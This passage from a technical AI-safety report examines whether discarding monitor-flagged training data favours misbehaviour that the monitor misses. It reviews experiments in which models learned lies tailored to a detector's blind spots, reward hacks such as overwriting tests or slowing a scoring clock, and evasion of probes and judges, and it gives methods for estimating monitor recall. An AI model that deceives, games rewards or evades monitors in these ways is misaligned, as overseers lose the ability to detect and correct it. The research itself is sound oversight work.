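The jump comes at a much higher recall than it would if the detector missed lies at random. In that case, the reward model could not predict which lies would escape and could learn only how often lies win overall. Given the simulated reviewers' rates, lies would win most comparisons only if recall fell below about 38%, and at 75% they would win about 27%. Deception took over at 75%, which suggests that the model learned to tell the particular lies that the detector misses. This is further evidence that recall averaged over all forms of misbehaviour can be misleading.

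Cundy and Gleave also used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without generating new answers. At realistic levels of detector recall, fewer than 25% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. The rate rose gradually as recall fell, roughly in line with the share of comparisons in which the deceptive answer was preferred. They suggest that the model couldn't learn to tailor its lies to the detector because it never got feedback on its own lies. This fits the difference between filtering once and filtering repeatedly.

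The results also depend on how far the model can move from its starting point. GRPO penalises departures from a reference model, which here was mostly honest. At a recall of about 70%, a stronger penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. At about 90% recall, the penalty's strength mattered much less. The 75% figure is therefore of limited use to other developers, because it depends on the penalty as well as the dataset. Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90% together with a strong penalty, but doubt that such strong penalties are practical for training frontier reasoning models.

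In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. The original study found no clear effect of size, but it tested only models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The new study also adjusted the penalty so that models of every size moved about equally far from their reference models. With the detector set to 99% recall, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The downward trend held in both families at recalls of 80% and above but was noisier below that.

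Even in the better result, a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data missed lies in 14% of the largest model's own answers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that penalises flagged answers with a negative reward instead of sending them for review. It did about as well as the original at high recall, but its results varied more at low recall. In both versions, the model learns from detected lies because training usually favours the truthful answer over them.

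Discarding the flagged comparisons would remove that lesson. Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, each between a truthful response and a lie, and a detector with 90% recall and no false alarms. If expensive reviewers handle the 900 detected lies, lies win about 180 of the 1,000 comparisons. If the developer discards those 900 instead, lies win 73 of the remaining 100, so filtering would turn a dataset that mostly favours truth into one that mostly favours lies. This illustration assumes that cheap reviewers prefer undetected lies. The success of either lie-detector scheme is therefore not evidence that discarding would work at the same recall.

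The second study's results on false positives carry over more easily. At 90% recall, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Detectors that the Hollinsworth team had trained on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14%. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, using detectors trained on other datasets raised the rate from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. A developer who discarded everything those detectors flagged for the Qwen model would lose around half of the honest data.

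Detection may have been easier in both studies than it would be in practice. The background facts in the prompt always revealed whether an answer was a lie, and neither study included models that reason before they answer. Both studies also used a formula to set the reviewers' preferences, so they can't show how real reviewers would treat a persuasive lie.

### What a model learns from the answers that remain

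Recall of 100% doesn't guarantee success either, because the remaining answers can still teach the model to hack. Wong and colleagues discarded every answer that met their definition of a hack in ten coding runs, but in four of them the model still learned to hack from the answers that remained. These included failed attempts at the hack and correct solutions that also overwrote the tests.

The correct solutions with overwritten tests are the more important group, since they earn full reward. Suppose the model solves 35% of problems and nearly all of its attempts are honest, so the mean reward is 1.55. An honest attempt scores 1.95 above the mean when it succeeds and 1.05 below when it fails, and over many attempts these cancel out. An attempt that overwrites the tests also gets +1.95 when its solution is correct. When its solution is wrong, it counts as a hack and the developer discards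 it, so the −1.05 is never applied. On average, training pushes the model towards overwriting by 0.35 × 1.95, or about 0.68 points per attempt.

Training penalises an honest model for its mistakes but not a model that overwrites the tests. Cursor's invalid tool calls spread for the same reason. Failed overwrites that stay in the batch weaken this effect slightly because they earn a low reward.

Removing flagged answers can end in a breakout even if the model gets no worse at coding. If it overwrites the tests in every answer and still solves 35% of the problems, up to 65% of its answers count as hacks. In the run that Wong and colleagues show in detail, most of the kept answers eventually overwrote the tests. Their explanation is that, without a penalty, the model "does not learn that the reward hack is the bad behavior."

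Hacking under perfect discarding was much lower in the earlier experiments, at 0.9% after training, but those runs were half as long and hacking was already rising slowly. Penalties based on the true labels kept hacking at about zero.

A broader definition would have avoided part of this problem. If the developer discards every answer that overwrites the tests, whether or not the solution is correct, the overwriting never earns a reward. In the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues combined discarding with a low threshold to remove attempted hacks as well as successful ones. However, this also discards correct solutions and a lot of harmless work.

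Training on a model's reasoning can have a similar effect even when the final answer is honest. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. They told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for the wrong one, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the honest solutions and checked them by hand, removing two or three hacks that a judge had missed. This left a small training set of 146 examples.

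They fine-tuned the model on these honest answers in two ways. When they kept the original instruction, hacking fell, as one would expect. When they replaced it with a neutral one, hacking on new problems of the same kind rose well above its level before training.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the answers. It mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. Fine-tuning on these examples without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. When the same researchers used this dataset to train other models, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often to begin with. For those two, the honest answers may have had more effect than the reasoning about the tests. In every model, though, changing the instruction led to more hacking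 than keeping it the same.

Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Models can sometimes pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text doesn't visibly express it, mostly when the two share a common origin. This could have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers itself, but it can't explain the whole effect, which also appeared in other models. Selection could also have contributed. If a problem is hard to hack, an answer that discusses the tests can still end honestly, so keeping honest answers might favour reasoning about the tests. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Fine-tuning on the code alone would show how much the reasoning contributed, but the researchers hadn't done this.

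Hacking fell in the version with the unchanged instruction, which is the closer match to ordinary discarding because developers normally train on trajectories under the same prompt that produced them. The warning applies to developers who collect trajectories under one prompt and train under another, for example when they distil from a model that had special instructions. The researchers doubt that the effect explains hacking in today's frontier models.

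Training in hackable environments may cause problems beyond hacking on the same kind of task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Hollinsworth and colleagues, found that models trained in such environments also developed unintended goals and behaved well in training but misbehaved afterwards. Neither Wong and colleagues nor the researchers who trained GPT-4o-mini measured whether removing hacks from the data prevents these problems.

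The remaining possibility is that the kept set contains real hacks that the monitor missed. Another group fine-tuned a model only on such hacks. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder 32B programming problems with deliberately wrong visible tests and counted an answer as a hack if it passed them. From about 5,000 answers, they collected roughly 400 hacks that a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4, had missed when it read the reasoning. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how openly each hack acknowledged the problem with the tests. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the 130 least open hacks and another on 233 that also included somewhat more open ones.

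| Fine-tuning data | Answers that hack | Hacks the monitor catches | Undetected hacks, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 49.7% | 2.4% |
| 130 least open hacks | 5.4% | 33.6% | 3.6% |
| 233 hacks, including more open ones | 3.4% | 56.5% | 1.5% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.)

Training on the 130 least open hacks made undetected hacking about one and a half times as common. Training on the larger set reduced both undetected hacking and hacking overall, even though the monitor had missed every hack in it. The researchers suggest that in the added examples the model discussed the wrong tests more openly and hacked less blatantly. The numbers are small. Each row covers 656 answers, and undetected hacks rose from about 16 to 24 with the smaller set and fell to about 10 with the larger one.

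This test of discarding is deliberately extreme in its data, since a real kept set would contain far more honest work than missed hacks. It is also mild in one way, because the researchers fine-tuned the model once and never rewarded it for hacking again. A single exposure to missed hacks seems to do limited damage. The coding runs with GRPO ended much worse. In those runs, each missed hack earned a reward, and the model could then produce more of them.

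The group also tried adding an instruction during fine-tuning that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removing it for the test. This is meant to make the model associate the behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it generally. When the group trained on the 130 least open hacks with each of three instructions, undetected hacks appeared in 1.9% to 2.3% of answers, compared with 3.6% without an instruction. A developer who has discarded the flagged trajectories doesn't know which of the others are hacks, so they would have to add the instruction to the whole kept set, including honest work. The experiment didn't test such a mixture.

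## How to measure the misbehaviour a monitor misses

In most of the experiments above, researchers could check every answer against a known loophole or a set of facts. A developer without such a check sees only the flag rate and has to estimate both the base rate of misbehaviour and the monitor's recall.

### Why flags aren't enough

If the developer knew the recall r and the false positive rate f, they could work out the base rate from the flag rate φ:

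b = (φ − f) / (r − f)

The flag rate of 12.5% in the report's first example could come from a misbehaviour rate of 10% with 80% recall or a rate of 30% with 30% recall. A low flag rate can therefore mean either that the model rarely misbehaves or that the monitor misses most of its misbehaviour.

Reviewing the flags by hand removes the false ones but doesn't show how much misbehaviour the monitor missed. In the mostly evadable batch of 10,000 trajectories from earlier, a careful review would leave 140 true flags. Those could be 95% of 147 misbehaving trajectories or 14% of 1,000.

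The formula is also sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate when misbehaviour is rare, because most flags are then false. If the flag rate is 5.5% and recall is 80%, the formula gives a base rate of about 0.7% when the false positive rate is 5%, and zero when it is 5.5%. Few developers will know their false positive rate that precisely.

### Auditing a random sample of unflagged trajectories

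The developer can instead inspect some of the trajectories that the monitor passed. Suppose they choose n at random from the U unflagged ones and find x that misbehave. They can then estimate that the monitor missed Ux / n in total. If T of its flags were correct,

recall ≈ T / (T + Ux / n)

In the mostly evadable batch, T is 140 and U is 9,410. An audit of 300 should find about 27 cases, which implies about 850 missed cases and a recall near 14%. The true figures are 860 and 14%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 590 to 1,200 missed cases, or a recall between 10% and 19%. This rules out the 95% recall that a test on catchable examples would have suggested.

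If an audit of 300 unflagged trajectories finds no misbehaviour, the rate among all unflagged trajectories could still be as high as 1% (a common rule puts the 95% upper limit at 3 / n). That would be 94 missed cases, so the developer can conclude only that recall is roughly 60% or more. To show that recall is at least 90%, they would have to inspect about 1,800 trajectories and find no cases. If there were only 14 true flags, they would have to inspect about ten times as many trajectories, which is more than the whole batch, so they would need to pool several batches.

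Auditing mostly the trajectories that scored just below the monitor's threshold can save effort, and it gives a valid estimate if the developer weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. But it works badly when the monitor gives missed cases very low scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. An agent that was supposed to speed up some GPU code instead made the scoring program's clock run at a thousandth of its true speed. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR also found that monitors rarely used the middle of the scoring scale, so there may be few borderline cases to audit.

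The estimate also depends on the auditor recognising misbehaviour. If the auditor recognises only half of the missed cases, the estimated number of missed cases will, on average, be half the true number, and the same holds for any other share. In the mostly evadable batch, 855 of the 860 missed cases are evadable. An auditor who recognised one in ten of those, and all the others, would expect to find about 3 cases in 300 instead of 27, and would put recall near 60%. An auditor who recognised none of the evadable cases would probably find nothing and also report a recall of roughly 60% or more. This could easily happen if the auditor is a language model with a prompt much like the monitor's.

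Even a careful person who reads the same transcript as the monitor may miss the same things, so the auditor needs evidence that the monitor lacks. For a coding task, they could run hidden tests, look at the final state of the files, or undo the suspect action and recalculate the score, as Kezendirane did with removed orders.

Auditors can also mistake harmless trajectories for misbehaviour. If they mislabel 2% of harmless trajectories, they would find about 6 cases in a sample of 300 even if the monitor had missed nothing, and would wrongly infer that it had missed nearly 190. Many cases are also hard to label. In one test of a classifier for intentional misbehaviour, researchers reviewed 25 flagged transcripts and judged 6 flags to be correct, 5 to be false and 14 to be ambiguous. A developer could calculate recall twice, counting the ambiguous cases first as misbehaviour and then as harmless.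 If the two results differ widely, the developer would need to clarify its definition of misbehaviour before trying to improve the monitor.

An audit can also estimate how often missed misbehaviour takes a form that the auditor hasn't yet seen. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) describes a method for software bugs. If s of the bugs in a sample of n encounters appeared exactly once, then s / n estimates the share of encounters that involve bugs absent from the sample. In simulations with known answers, the average estimate was never below the true share. If 24 of the 27 cases in the audit above belong to a few common forms and the other 3 are each the only example of their form, then about 3 in 27, or 11%, of the missed cases probably belong to unseen forms. This estimate includes only forms that the auditor would recognise if they appeared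 in the sample.

When METR built its dataset, its searches for unprompted misbehaviour may have missed more cases than they found. METR looked for unusual scores, searched for keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used models to classify transcripts, which produced at most 184 unprompted examples. Another 8,229 transcripts were labelled harmless, but nobody had reviewed them by hand. Based on the transcripts that people did review, METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong, which would be around 490 transcripts. The comparison is rough, because METR did not choose transcripts for review at random and it counts fairly mild behaviour, such as hardcoding a solution, as misbehaviour.

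### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists have a similar problem because they can't catch every animal in a population. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many of them turn up in a later catch. Researchers now use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate numbers of infections or drug users from incomplete lists, as *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) describes.

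Two monitors can take the place of the two catches. Suppose that monitor A catches n₁ misbehaving trajectories, monitor B catches n₂, and m of these are the same. If A is equally likely to catch a case whether or not B does, then the share of B's catches that A also caught, m / n₂, is a fair estimate of A's recall. Dividing A's catches by this recall gives the total number of cases:

N = n₁n₂ / m

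This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in Gaza, derives it from the expected overlap between two lists. The method needs no audit of unflagged trajectories, but someone must review the flags first. False flags from the two monitors may overlap very little, and leaving them in would then inflate the estimated total.

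*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a slightly corrected version for two classifiers that searched a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49 markets, a search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. The estimated total is 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. This estimate is too low if the markets that one classifier catches are also easier for the other to catch, so the paper presents it as a diagnostic rather than a real total.

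This bias can be very large for monitors. Suppose a batch contains 100 catchable cases and 900 evadable ones. Two monitors each catch 90 of the catchable cases, including 81 that both catch, and neither catches any of the evadable ones. The estimated total is 90 × 90 / 81 = 100, so each monitor's recall appears to be 90%, when it is actually 9%. The corrected formula gives a 95% interval of about 98 to 102, although the true total is 1,000, because the interval reflects only chance variation among cases that at least one monitor can catch.

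When the monitors specialise in different forms of misbehaviour, the method overestimates the total instead. Suppose there are 100 cases of deleted tests and 100 of copied answers. Monitor A catches 90 of the deleted tests and 10 of the copied answers, and monitor B does the reverse. If their errors are independent within each form, they will have 9 + 9 = 18 catches in common. The estimate is then 100 × 100 / 18, or about 556, when the true total is 200. Estimating each form separately fixes this, since 90 × 10 / 9 is 100 for both. Separate estimates still miss any form that neither monitor catches, because the developer has no cases of it to count.

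Monitors seem more likely to share blind spots than to miss different things. In the experiment described earlier, nine language models shared far more errors than they would have if their errors were independent. Training against one judge can also weaken others. Wong and colleagues penalised a model in three runs using Qwen3 235B as the judge, and that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. They then tested three judges that had played no part in those runs. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. The intervals are wide (12% to 48% for GLM 5.1, for example), but none includes zero. A held-out monitor is therefore better for measurement than the training monitor, but it can miss many of the same hacks.

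People can share a monitor's blind spots too. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports OpenAI's claim that the monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. If we treat the employees' reports as the second list, m equals n₂, and the formula implies that the monitor missed nothing. But employees tend to report misbehaviour that stands out to someone reading the conversation, which should also be the easiest kind for a monitor to catch. OpenAI says the monitor also found incidents that employees had not reported, which shows that employees missed some cases but not how many the monitor missed. Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. In an online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's account of the system, one commenter worried that a scheming model might choose not to report itself if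 it also served as the monitor.

Epidemiologists can avoid assuming that two lists are independent by using an "anchor stream", which means drawing one of the lists as a random sample of the population. Being in a random sample can't depend on being on the other list. A developer can do the same by auditing trajectories chosen at random from the whole batch. This brings back the work of auditing, but the developer can still use a second monitor to decide where to look, because a trajectory that only one monitor flags reveals at least one kind of case that the other misses.

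### Planting misbehaviour of a known form

If developers deliberately add misbehaving trajectories to the data, they know how many they added, and recall on each form of misbehaviour is the share of these that the monitor flags. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses this method. METR gives an agent a software task along with a secret side task, then shows the monitor the transcript without the instructions for the side task. METR sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of runs in which the agent does only the main task. The six main tasks would take a person between 2 minutes and 4 hours each.

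A developer can use planted cases to estimate the total number of natural ones. If the monitor has correctly flagged t natural cases of some form and its recall on planted cases of that form is r, the total is about t / r. In the mostly evadable batch, the 140 true flags consist of 95 catchable cases and 45 evadable ones. Suppose the developer plants 200 cases of each form, and the monitor flags 190 of the catchable ones but only 10 of the evadable ones. The estimates are 95 / 0.95 = 100 catchable cases and 45 / 0.05 = 900 evadable ones, which match the true totals.

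The estimate for the evadable form is imprecise because the monitor detected few plants. With 10 flags from 200 plants, recall on that form could be from about 3% to 9%, which would mean between 500 and 1,600 natural cases. If the monitor flagged no cases of some form, planted or natural, the formula would give 0 / 0, which is no estimate at all. The method also can't measure a form that the developer never thought to plant.

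The other difficulty is planting misbehaviour that resembles what the model does by itself. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage or underperform on tasks. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model remove the mentions. METR thinks these prompted examples are often obvious and warns that its monitors may do worse against real attempts. Prompting models to hack their rewards worked poorly, so METR's examples of reward hacking mostly occurred without prompting. Those are more realistic, but they include only hacks that a search could find, which might also be the ones a monitor finds easily.

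Planted examples are most reliable for misbehaviour whose effects a program can check, such as altering a protected file. They are much less reliable for misbehaviour defined by intent. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning that it will leave a security hole on purpose, and then does so. If a developer deletes that sentence to make the test harder, the code is unchanged, but a reader can no longer tell whether the hole was deliberate, so a monitor that passes it hasn't clearly made an error.

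Recall figures from plants also apply only at the threshold where the developer measured them. METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking at a 5% false positive rate. In the test that produced the 14 ambiguous transcripts, other researchers ran a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 on METR's examples, set to flag only about 0.1% of ordinary transcripts. It caught 7% of the reward hacking. The two results aren't directly comparable, because that classifier was looking for intentional violations. But a company with millions of transcripts could not review 5% of them and might well choose a threshold this strict. The same classifier's recall ranged from 0% to 85% across kinds of synthetic misbehaviour, so an average over the plants would mostly reflect how many of each kind the researchers had made.

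### Estimating the rate of very rare hacks

A hack that appears once in a million attempts could still spread if training rewards it, but a developer would need millions of samples to observe it. Importance sampling is meant to reduce that number. The developer makes the hack more common, then gives each hack a small weight in the estimate to correct for the increase.

Suppose that a model hacks half the time after it begins its reasoning in a certain way, and never hacks otherwise. It begins that way by itself only once in 100,000 attempts. The developer forces this opening in a tenth of 1,000 samples and sees about 50 hacks. Each one gets a weight equal to the opening's natural probability divided by its artificial one, or 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one hack in 200,000 attempts. In general, for m samples of one task,

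estimated hack rate = (1 / m) × Σ Eᵢ p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

where Eᵢ is 1 if sample i hacks and 0 if it doesn't, yᵢ is the opening of its reasoning, p is the probability that the model would write that opening unprompted, and q is the probability that the developer's method would produce it.

The estimate is too low if the model can reach the hack through openings that the developer rarely samples. EleutherAI, a research group, tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b while fine-tuning it on coding exploits. To get natural-looking openings, the researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then took openings from the reasoning that this copy wrote. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated about 3 exploits per billion attempts, but direct sampling found about 3 per 10,000, or 100,000 times as many. At several early checkpoints, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low.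 Later estimates were much closer, once exploits were common enough to count directly, though some were above 100%.

The early estimates failed because the first exploits looked accidental. The researchers observed 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, and in 62.5% of them the model's reasoning contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The borrowed openings led the model towards deliberate exploits, so they missed the ones that looked accidental, which were more common.

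A developer therefore can't use a tiny estimate to show that a hack is too rare to matter. The trend in the estimates may be more useful. The researchers could use the slope over the first few checkpoints to perfectly separate exploits that later exceeded a 10% rate from those that didn't. But this test was easy, with only 16 cases, and mainly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, so the method still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning, where a model can also discover exploits that nobody has listed.

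### Looking for a different signal

Two monitors are more likely to make different mistakes if they rely on different evidence. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector called TRACE, which measures how early in its reasoning a model could have obtained the reward, regardless of whether the reasoning looks suspicious.

TRACE is based on the idea that a hack usually takes less effort than honest work. It cuts the model's reasoning off at several points, such as 10% and 40% of its length, forces an answer at each, and plots the average reward against the share of reasoning used. If a maths problem contains a leaked answer, a model that relies on the leak can answer correctly almost from the start, even if its full reasoning looks like a proper derivation, so the area under the curve is large. TRACE flags a response if this area is larger than the average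 for the model before training.

The researchers compared TRACE with monitors that read the model's reasoning, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On maths problems with a leaked answer, TRACE scored 0.88 for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, while the reasoning monitor scored 0.52. On coding problems with a leaked solution, TRACE scored 0.59 for a smaller model and the reasoning monitor scored 0.05, even though the prompt told the model not to cheat and to say so if it used the solution.

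This signal has weaknesses too. An honest model may also know the answer to an easy problem early, and an exploit that takes many steps to set up could look like honest effort. The threshold is only sound if the untrained model doesn't hack. That was nearly true of Wong and colleagues' coding model, but their medical model was sycophantic before training. The method also requires written reasoning. Wang and colleagues had to leave out one small model because it learned to hack without writing any, and Wong and colleagues trained their models with reasoning switched off.

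Even so, a detector of this kind provides a better second list than another language model reading the same transcript. If TRACE flags many trajectories that a judge passes, and a review confirms the misbehaviour, the judge's recall is lower than one would have estimated by comparing two similar judges.

### How recall changes during training

Any estimate of recall goes out of date as the model learns, because the model may write different hacks or the monitor may respond differently to the same ones. The experiments by Wong and colleagues include an example of each.

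The hacks changed in the biography task, where the probe's recall was 68% on its own training data but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged. A developer who had correctly flagged 300 hacks would estimate a total of about 440 from the first figure and 1,000 from the second. The lower estimate would leave out about 560 of the roughly 700 hacks the probe missed.

The other example is the penalised coding run in which the model never hacked but the probe lost sensitivity. The researchers tested the probe on a fixed set of known hacks before and after training, and its recall fell from 89% to 48%. If the model had begun to hack later, the probe might have missed about half of the hacks. Without this test, the training would have looked like a success, because the probe's false flags fell from about 60% of answers to almost none by step 400.

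Penalties caused the fall to 48%, and discarding didn't change the probe's scores in this way. So a change in the hacks themselves is probably the greater risk for a developer who discards flagged trajectories. Rescoring a fixed set of known hacks at every checkpoint takes little effort and would reveal a change in the model's activations, but the developer has to keep auditing new trajectories to detect a change in the hacks.

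### Published figures on base rates and recall

Developers and institutes have published several figures that look like base rates or recalls. They count different things, as the table shows.

| Source | What it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Share of reward-hacking transcripts that its best monitor caught, at a 5% false positive rate | 87% |
| METR | The same for deliberate underperformance, mostly in prompted examples | 78% |
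| OpenAI, via IT Brief UK | Moderate-severity alerts over five months of internal coding | About 1,000, from tens of millions of trajectories |
| Qwen Team | Trajectories its monitor flagged, for models trained without and with it | 37.76% and 1.31% |
| Xiaomi | Hacks its system confirmed during training | Under 2% |
| *Steering RL Training* | Answers that hacked or tried to hack before training, according to a program | 0.09% |

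Only the last row gives a base rate in the sense used here, because a program checked every answer. That row comes from a research environment with one known loophole. A reader would need the recall of the developers' detectors on the same trajectories to turn the Qwen and Xiaomi figures into base rates.

OpenAI's figure, at most one alert per 10,000 trajectories, is the hardest to interpret. Many of the alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. This could mean that such behaviour is extremely rare or that the monitor has low recall on it, and the absence of alerts does not show which.

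METR gives the most usable recall figures, but says the frequency of labels in its dataset is not a meaningful base rate because of how it chose the transcripts. It also found, by other means, a few obvious hacks that its monitors had missed. Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor made little difference to the detection of reward hacking but noticeably reduced detection of deliberate underperformance. The 78% would therefore be too high for a developer whose models don't show their reasoning.

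### A test that would separate the two outcomes

To tell whether discarding made undetected misbehaviour more or less common, a developer has to apply these methods to several models and compare the results. The developer could train copies of the same model on the same tasks in three ways: keeping every trajectory, discarding the flagged ones, and discarding the same number at random. The copy trained with random discards shows how much of any effect comes from having less data.

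After each round of training, or at regular checkpoints in reinforcement learning, the developer samples new, unfiltered trajectories from every model on the same tasks. A held-out monitor scores all of them. Auditors label a random sample and record the form of any misbehaviour, without knowing which model produced a trajectory, how much training that model had received or whether a monitor flagged the trajectory. The developer then calculates the percentage of all trajectories that contain each form, not each form's share of the misbehaviour.

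The table gives the predictions for a model trained with discarding, compared with one trained on everything.

| Effect of discarding | Forms the monitor catches | Forms it misses | Recall on new trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model more honest in general | Rarer | Rarer, and still rarer in later rounds | Roughly steady if both fall together |
| Selects for missed forms | Rarer | More common after a few rounds, with a growing gap | Falls |
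| Affects only what the monitor catches | Rarer | About equally common | Falls, then levels off |

Recall falls in two of the three rows, so a fall in recall doesn't prove that discarding has made undetected misbehaviour more common. Those two rows differ in how often the forms of misbehaviour that the monitor misses occur.

The test has to run for enough rounds. In the earlier five-round example, undetected misbehaviour after one round was 2.7% with discarding and 3.3% without it, so a developer who stopped there would reach the wrong conclusion about the long run. After two rounds, it was 6.8% with discarding and 6.4% without, and the developer would need to audit about 60,000 trajectories from each model to detect such a small difference reliably. After three rounds, it was 16.2% and 9.7%, and about 400 trajectories from each model would be enough. These sample sizes give an 80% chance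 of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level if the auditors make no errors.

The developer also needs several runs of each kind, because auditing more trajectories from one run is little help in predicting how another would turn out. Suppose hacking emerged in 8 of 10 runs with discarding and 4 of 10 without. If discarding had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 17% of the time, so even ten runs of each kind might not be enough to tell whether it does. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, each run took 8 to 12 hours on an H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. Thirty runs at that scale would take 240 to 360 chip-hours, which is affordable for a research group, though the audits would add to the cost.

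The held-out monitor can check far more trajectories than the auditors can, but its recall may fall during training, as it did for the three judges above. The developer should therefore compare its results with the audit's in every round, separately for each version of training. If its recall falls faster in the runs with discarding, its raw counts would make discarding look better than it is. The developer also shouldn't use it to choose checkpoints or tune the training, because that selects for misbehaviour it misses.

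The results may differ between forms of misbehaviour. Discarding flagged trajectories might make the model copy fewer answers, including in cases the monitor misses, while a different exploit that also evades the monitor becomes more common. If an audit recorded only whether each trajectory misbehaved, these changes could cancel out and appear as no effect.
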